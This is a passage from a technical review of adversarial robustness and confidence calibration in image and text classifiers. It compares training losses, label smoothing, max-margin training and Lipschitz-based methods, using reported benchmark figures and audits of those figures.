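This loss is 0.69 for r = 0.5, 1.20 for r = 0.9 and 2.31 for r = 0.99. The best model therefore gives each class a probability of one half where the two ranges overlap, and training cannot bring the adversarial loss below ln 2. With seven copies of the first image and three of the second, the best r is 0.7 and the lowest loss is 0.61, the same as if images in the overlap belonged to class A 70% of the time.

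*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) gives the lowest possible adversarial cross-entropy in the general case. Let ψ(x) be the probability that a model can guarantee for the true class of image x under attack. If an attacker can move several images from different classes to a common point, their ψ values must add up to at most 1. The lowest possible loss is the smallest average of −ln ψ(x) that satisfies every such constraint. Suppose three equally common images belong to different classes. If the attacker can move any two of them to a common point, but not all three, the best ψ is one half for each image and the loss is 0.69. If the attacker can move all three to a common point, the best ψ is one third for each and the loss is 1.10.

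The bound holds for every classifier. For a finite training set, computing it is a convex problem, and checking only small groups of classes still gives a valid, though possibly weaker, bound. Earlier bounds of this kind used the loss 1 − p_y. In the two-image example, that loss averages one half for every r, so it would not determine the probabilities.

Cross-entropy determines the probabilities only where the ranges overlap. A model reaches the minimum if it gives each class one half in the overlap and gives the correct class at least one half elsewhere in each range, so the objective allows a confidence of 1 on the two clean images. With a budget of 0.4, the ranges no longer overlap, and the loss again has no minimum. Whether adversarial training makes a network less confident on ordinary images therefore depends on how smoothly the network can change its output between them, and has to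 be measured.

Adversarial training remains the main defence. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most reliable one, with AutoAttack as the default test. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy has risen from 46% for Mądry and colleagues' best network in 2017 to 67% for the one that Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked in April 2026. The 67% is not a record, since the top entries in public rankings tend to use larger networks, but an error rate of about a third is still high for small photographs in ten classes.

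### Less confident, but not always better calibrated

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. They define overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, and the robust ones were less confident in both cases. Under PGD, the ordinary networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The paper gives these average calibration errors:

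| Networks | Clean images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The clean figure for ordinary networks is too large to be an expected calibration error in the usual sense. An overconfident network that is 93% accurate can have an error of at most 0.07, because confidence can't exceed 1. The table therefore supports the direction of the difference but not its size. The comparison also mixes two changes, since some of the robust networks had extra training data and their counterparts did not.

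Grabinski and colleagues add that robust networks are not always better calibrated on clean images. In a later experiment, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD adversarial training. The ordinary network was 92.95% accurate and its average confidence was about 97.7%, a gap of 4.70 points. The adversarially trained network was 86.99% accurate and its average confidence was about 94.6%, a gap of 7.63 points. The adversarially trained network was less confident but also worse calibrated, because its accuracy was about 6 points lower and its confidence only about 3 points lower.

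Low confidence can still be a useful sign of a wrong answer. Grabinski and colleagues found that robust networks' confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones, especially in networks with improved downsampling layers and activation functions. On attacks unlike those used in training, however, their confidence separated the two about as badly as that of ordinary networks.

Some forms of adversarial training even raise confidence, which can make a model appear more robust than it is. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, studied this in text classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. The attacks swap words or characters, guided by how much each swap changes the model's output. In the table, "sharpened" means that the researchers divided the ordinary classifier's logits by a very low temperature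 after training, and "flattened" means that they used a very high one. DDi is an adversarial training algorithm that normalises the gradient.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Average confidence | Accuracy, TextFooler | Accuracy, PWWS | Accuracy, DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 97.1% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary, sharpened | 89.0% | 99.98% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
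| Ordinary, flattened | 89.0% | 50.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| PGD adversarial training | 88.2% | 97.6% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 26.1% |
| DDi adversarial training | 87.9% | 99.97% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |

The first three rows show one classifier at three temperatures, and it has the same adversarial examples at each. The sharpened version looks about three times as robust because its confidence hardly changes when the attacker swaps a word. DDi looks equally robust for the same reason. When Raina and colleagues added gradient normalisation to ordinary training, without any adversarial examples, accuracy under TextFooler rose to 47.2%. Most of these gains disappeared once the attacker corrected the temperature.

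Ordinary PGD training gave smaller improvements but did not produce extreme confidence. Adding DeepWordBug examples to the training set raised accuracy to 37.4% under DeepWordBug but only to 22.4% under TextFooler. Much of the protection was therefore specific to the attack used in training.

### Softer labels and smaller logits

A cheaper way to limit confidence is to stop asking for certainty. Label smoothing takes a small share s of the label's weight and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

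q_y = 1 − s + s/K, and q_k = s/K for every other class k

With ten classes and s = 0.1, the label gives 0.91 to the true class and 0.01 to each of the others. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the label, which happens when the true class's logit is ln 91, or about 4.5, higher than each of the others. Raising that gap to 10 would increase the loss from 0.50 to 0.90, so training no longer pushes the logits apart without limit.

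A penalty on logit size has a similar effect:

CE + λ Σ_k z_k²

With two classes and λ = 0.01, the best logit gap is about 3.4, which gives a confidence of 0.966. The focal loss, −(1 − p_y)^γ ln p_y, instead reduces the loss on images that the network already classifies confidently. When γ = 2 and p_y = 0.9, the focal loss is a hundredth of the cross-entropy.

All three act only on the outputs. A network can shrink its logits by scaling down its last layer, which doesn't move the decision boundary, so smaller logits don't guarantee any robustness.

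Chiron and colleagues tested label smoothing and the focal loss on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with an L2 budget of 0.5:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | Confidence minus accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.95% | 4.72% | +4.70 | 0.28% |
| Label smoothing | 93.11% | 6.00% | −4.81 | 0.57% |
| Focal loss | 93.08% | 1.68% | +1.63 | 0.13% |
| PGD adversarial training | 86.99% | 7.67% | +7.63 | 61.88% |

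Label smoothing turned overconfidence into underconfidence, and the focal loss removed most of the miscalibration. Neither gave useful robustness to adversarial examples. The most robust network in the table was also the worst calibrated. The comparison did not include a logit penalty, but the scaling argument applies directly to such a penalty.

### Replacing cross-entropy

Other researchers have tried to change how the network treats the wrong classes. Tianyu Pang and colleagues proposed reverse cross-entropy in 2018 as part of a method for detecting adversarial examples. The training label gives zero to the true class and an equal share to every other class:

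RCE = −(1/(K − 1)) Σ_{k≠y} ln p_k

The network learns to rank the true class last, and at prediction time it flips the sign of every logit. The aim is to learn features that separate altered images from genuine ones. The loss rewards equal probabilities for the wrong classes, but it still pushes the network towards certainty. With K classes, if the true class leads equal rivals by m after the flip, the loss is ln(K − 1 + e^(−m)), which keeps falling as m grows. This push weakens sooner than under ordinary cross-entropy. With ten classes and a large m, the remaining possible reduction in loss is about 1/81 as large. Softmax can still saturate in such a network, so a failed cross-entropy attack is weak evidence that the network is robust.

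Chen, Liang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, combined the two goals in a single loss:

GCE = −p_y^α H(q) / ln(K − 1)

where q_k = p_k/(1 − p_y) is each wrong class's share of the remaining probability, and H(q) is the entropy of those shares. The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, but its description only fits this version. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the true class has all the probability and the wrong classes are level. In their attack tests α was 1/3. For a cat photograph with probabilities of 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox, the loss is −0.79. Splitting the remainder equally between dog and fox would lower it to −0.95, while ordinary cross-entropy would not change at all.

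Chen and colleagues describe the result as "adversarial defense for free", since training needs no attacks and clean accuracy rose slightly. Their own CIFAR-10 tests, with an L∞ budget of 0.04, are less encouraging:

| Attack | Accuracy after cross-entropy training | Accuracy after GCE training |
|---|---|---|
| One signed step | 14.76% | 41.22% |
| Basic iterative method, 10 steps | 0.25% | 19.59% |
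| Iterated steps with momentum | 0% | 15.44% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0% | 5.91% |

Most of the advantage disappears with more attack steps and a random start, and the rest is doubtful because two results suggest that the attacks got stuck. Under the attack with momentum, accuracy fell only from 15.44% to 12.69% when the budget grew fivefold, although a budget of 0.2 is large enough to change an image drastically. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack failed on 25.6% of digits even though it sets no limit on the size of the change. Adding the new loss to adversarial training, a defence that already worked, raised accuracy under PGD only from 41.50% to 41.57%.

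Pang and colleagues later dropped softmax cross-entropy from training altogether. Their network outputs a list of features g(x) instead of class scores, and each class has a fixed centre μ_k among the possible feature vectors. Training pulls each image towards the centre of its class. Tramèr and colleagues write this Max-Mahalanobis centre loss as

MMC = ½‖g(x) − μ_y‖

and the predicted class is the one with the nearest centre. The original evaluation turned the distances back into logits, z_k = −‖g(x) − μ_k‖, applied softmax and attacked with cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. At such a gap, the rivals' probabilities are about 10⁻⁸⁷, far too small for a 32-bit number.

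Dividing the logits by a large constant, as in attacks on defensive distillation, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The auditors then stopped using softmax and, for each wrong class k, changed the image to minimise the squared distance ‖g(x) − μ_k‖² directly. At a perturbation budget of 0.031, this attack reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

Saturation was therefore only part of the problem. Unlike the earlier attack, the final one dropped softmax and tried every wrong class in turn, and the audit doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Tramèr and colleagues chose this defence to represent defences that replace cross-entropy in training. They advise reconsidering the attack's loss whenever a defender changes the training loss, because a formula that works well for one kind of output may work badly for another.

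### Aiming at the distance to the boundary

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training starts from the quantity that matters to an attacker, the length of the shortest change that causes an error. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, estimate this distance for each training image and try to increase it. To find the boundary, they use a soft version of the margin loss:

SLM = ln Σ_{k≠y} exp(z_k) − z_y

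With ten classes, it exceeds the ordinary margin loss by at most ln 9, or about 2.2. It is zero when the true class has a probability of exactly one half. Since cross-entropy equals ln(1 + e^SLM), the chain rule gives

∇CE = (1 − p_y) ∇SLM

The two gradients point in the same direction, both for the pixels and for the weights. At a confidence of 0.98, the cross-entropy gradient is a fiftieth as long. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign makes the same changes with either loss, unless rounding interferes. MMA training thus differs from ordinary adversarial training in where it applies the loss:

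1. If the network misclassifies an image, lower the cross-entropy on the image itself.
2. Otherwise, run PGD, then search along the line from the image through the result for the point where SLM is zero.
3. If that point is closer than a chosen limit, lower the cross-entropy there.
4. Add cross-entropy on the clean images, with a third of the total weight.

The last part is included because training only at the boundary flattened the loss around each image so much that the boundary was hard to find with PGD.

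Ding and colleagues proved that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient of an input's distance to the decision boundary with respect to the weights is proportional to the gradient of the loss at the nearest boundary point. Lowering the loss at that point therefore increases the distance. Adversarial training with a fixed perturbation budget affects the distance less directly. If the budget is smaller than the distance, training raises a lower bound on the distance. If the budget is larger, training raises only an upper bound, and the distance itself may shrink.

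Their experiments support this account. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a fixed budget of 24/255 gave only 10.9% clean accuracy, about the same as guessing. When the budget grew to 24/255 over 50 epochs, clean accuracy was 58.4% and accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 41.1%. In a separate L2 experiment, 37.8% of sampled training images were within 0.05 of the boundary after training with a fixed budget, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

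In the main comparison, an MMA network was 84.4% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, 47.2% under attacks with a budget of 8/255 and 18.9% at 16/255. On the same tests, a network trained with PGD at 8/255 scored 85.1%, 46.5% and 12.3%, and a TRADES network scored 84.9%, 52.9% and 18.2%. Ding and colleagues used 320 attacks per image, all versions of PGD and some made on other networks. They also ran a gradient-free attack on 100 images and found no further adversarial examples.

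AutoAttack found many more adversarial examples for the MMA network, though the TRADES result held up. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the MMA network kept only about 40% accuracy at 8/255, some 7 points below Ding and colleagues' figure. This is probably because untargeted attacks miss wrong classes that are easier to reach on such networks, as Croce and Hein's targeted tests suggested. Hundreds of untargeted attacks can all miss the same easy class, and so can a gradient-free search that tries to increase the same loss.

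Robey gives attacker and defender objectives that really differ. In ordinary adversarial training, both use cross-entropy, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In the non-zero-sum version, the attacker looks for an actual error and the defender trains on whatever the attacker finds:

minimise the average of CE(x + δ*, y), where δ* maximises max_{j≠y} (z_j − z_y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attack, called BETA, runs once against each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. Choosing by margin ensures that it never passes over a misclassified example for a correctly classified one with a higher loss. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy, because lowering it makes errors less likely. On CIFAR-10, BETA needs nine runs per image at every training step, so it takes more computation than standard adversarial training. Robey and colleagues report about the same robustness as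 with the standard method, but without the usual decline in robust accuracy late in training.

### Robustness and calibration together

Two methods from 2026 use confidence as a guide during adversarial or certified training. The first, by Luo and colleagues, starts from inverse adversarial examples, which are images altered to lower the loss instead of raising it. Earlier methods had used the network's confident outputs on these images as targets for its outputs on attacked images. Luo and colleagues found that this confidence often came from the background. Removing the background lowered accuracy on some ImageNet classes but raised it on others, so they estimate whether the background helps for each image and correct the target logits accordingly. They report higher robustness than comparable methods on CIFAR and ImageNet, along with better clean accuracy. The method aims to base high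 confidence on better evidence, rather than to make confidence match accuracy.

LiST, the method of Chiron and colleagues, aims at calibration directly. It relies on the Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how far the logits can move per unit of L2 change in the image. If the network is right by a logit margin of M, no L2 change shorter than

M/(√2 L)

can alter the prediction. This is a proof and not the result of a failed attack. Dividing the logits by a temperature shrinks M and L equally, so it can calibrate a network without making it any more robust. Limiting L during training changes what the network learns, and so can affect both.

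After each epoch, LiST finds the temperature T that would best calibrate the network on held-out images, and divides the limit L by T. An overconfident network has T above 1, which lowers the limit. For example, if L is 40 and T is 1.25, the next limit is 32. Training stops once L settles, which on CIFAR-10 happened at about 35 from every starting value tested. An optional offset subtracts a constant from the true class's logit inside the loss, so that logit must exceed the others by a wider margin to reach the same loss.

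In the table, AutoAttack has an L2 budget of 0.5, while the proofs cover only changes up to 36/255, or about 0.14.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Provably robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed L = 4 | 78.17% | 13.46% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| Fixed L = 32 | 86.73% | 1.60% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| Fixed L = 128 | 88.55% | 5.51% | 32.76% | 0.77% |
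| LiST | 86.59% | 0.79% | 43.29% | 34.52% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93% | 1.17% | 53.04% | 63.06% |
| PGD adversarial training | 86.99% | 7.67% | 61.88% | – |

LiST has the lowest calibration error and reaches it without searching over L. Its provable figure is less certain, because another table in the same paper gives 25.78% for LiST at full training size, with a calibration error of 1.27%.

LiST is more robust than ordinary training, which leaves a network with only 0.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. But PGD training did almost 19 points better than LiST at about the same clean accuracy. The PGD network was poorly calibrated, but Chiron and colleagues deliberately compared all the methods without any correction after training. Fitting a single temperature on held-out images is easy and would probably remove much of the network's overconfidence without changing any predictions. LiST's stronger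 advantage is its guarantee, which PGD training can't offer even with temperature scaling.
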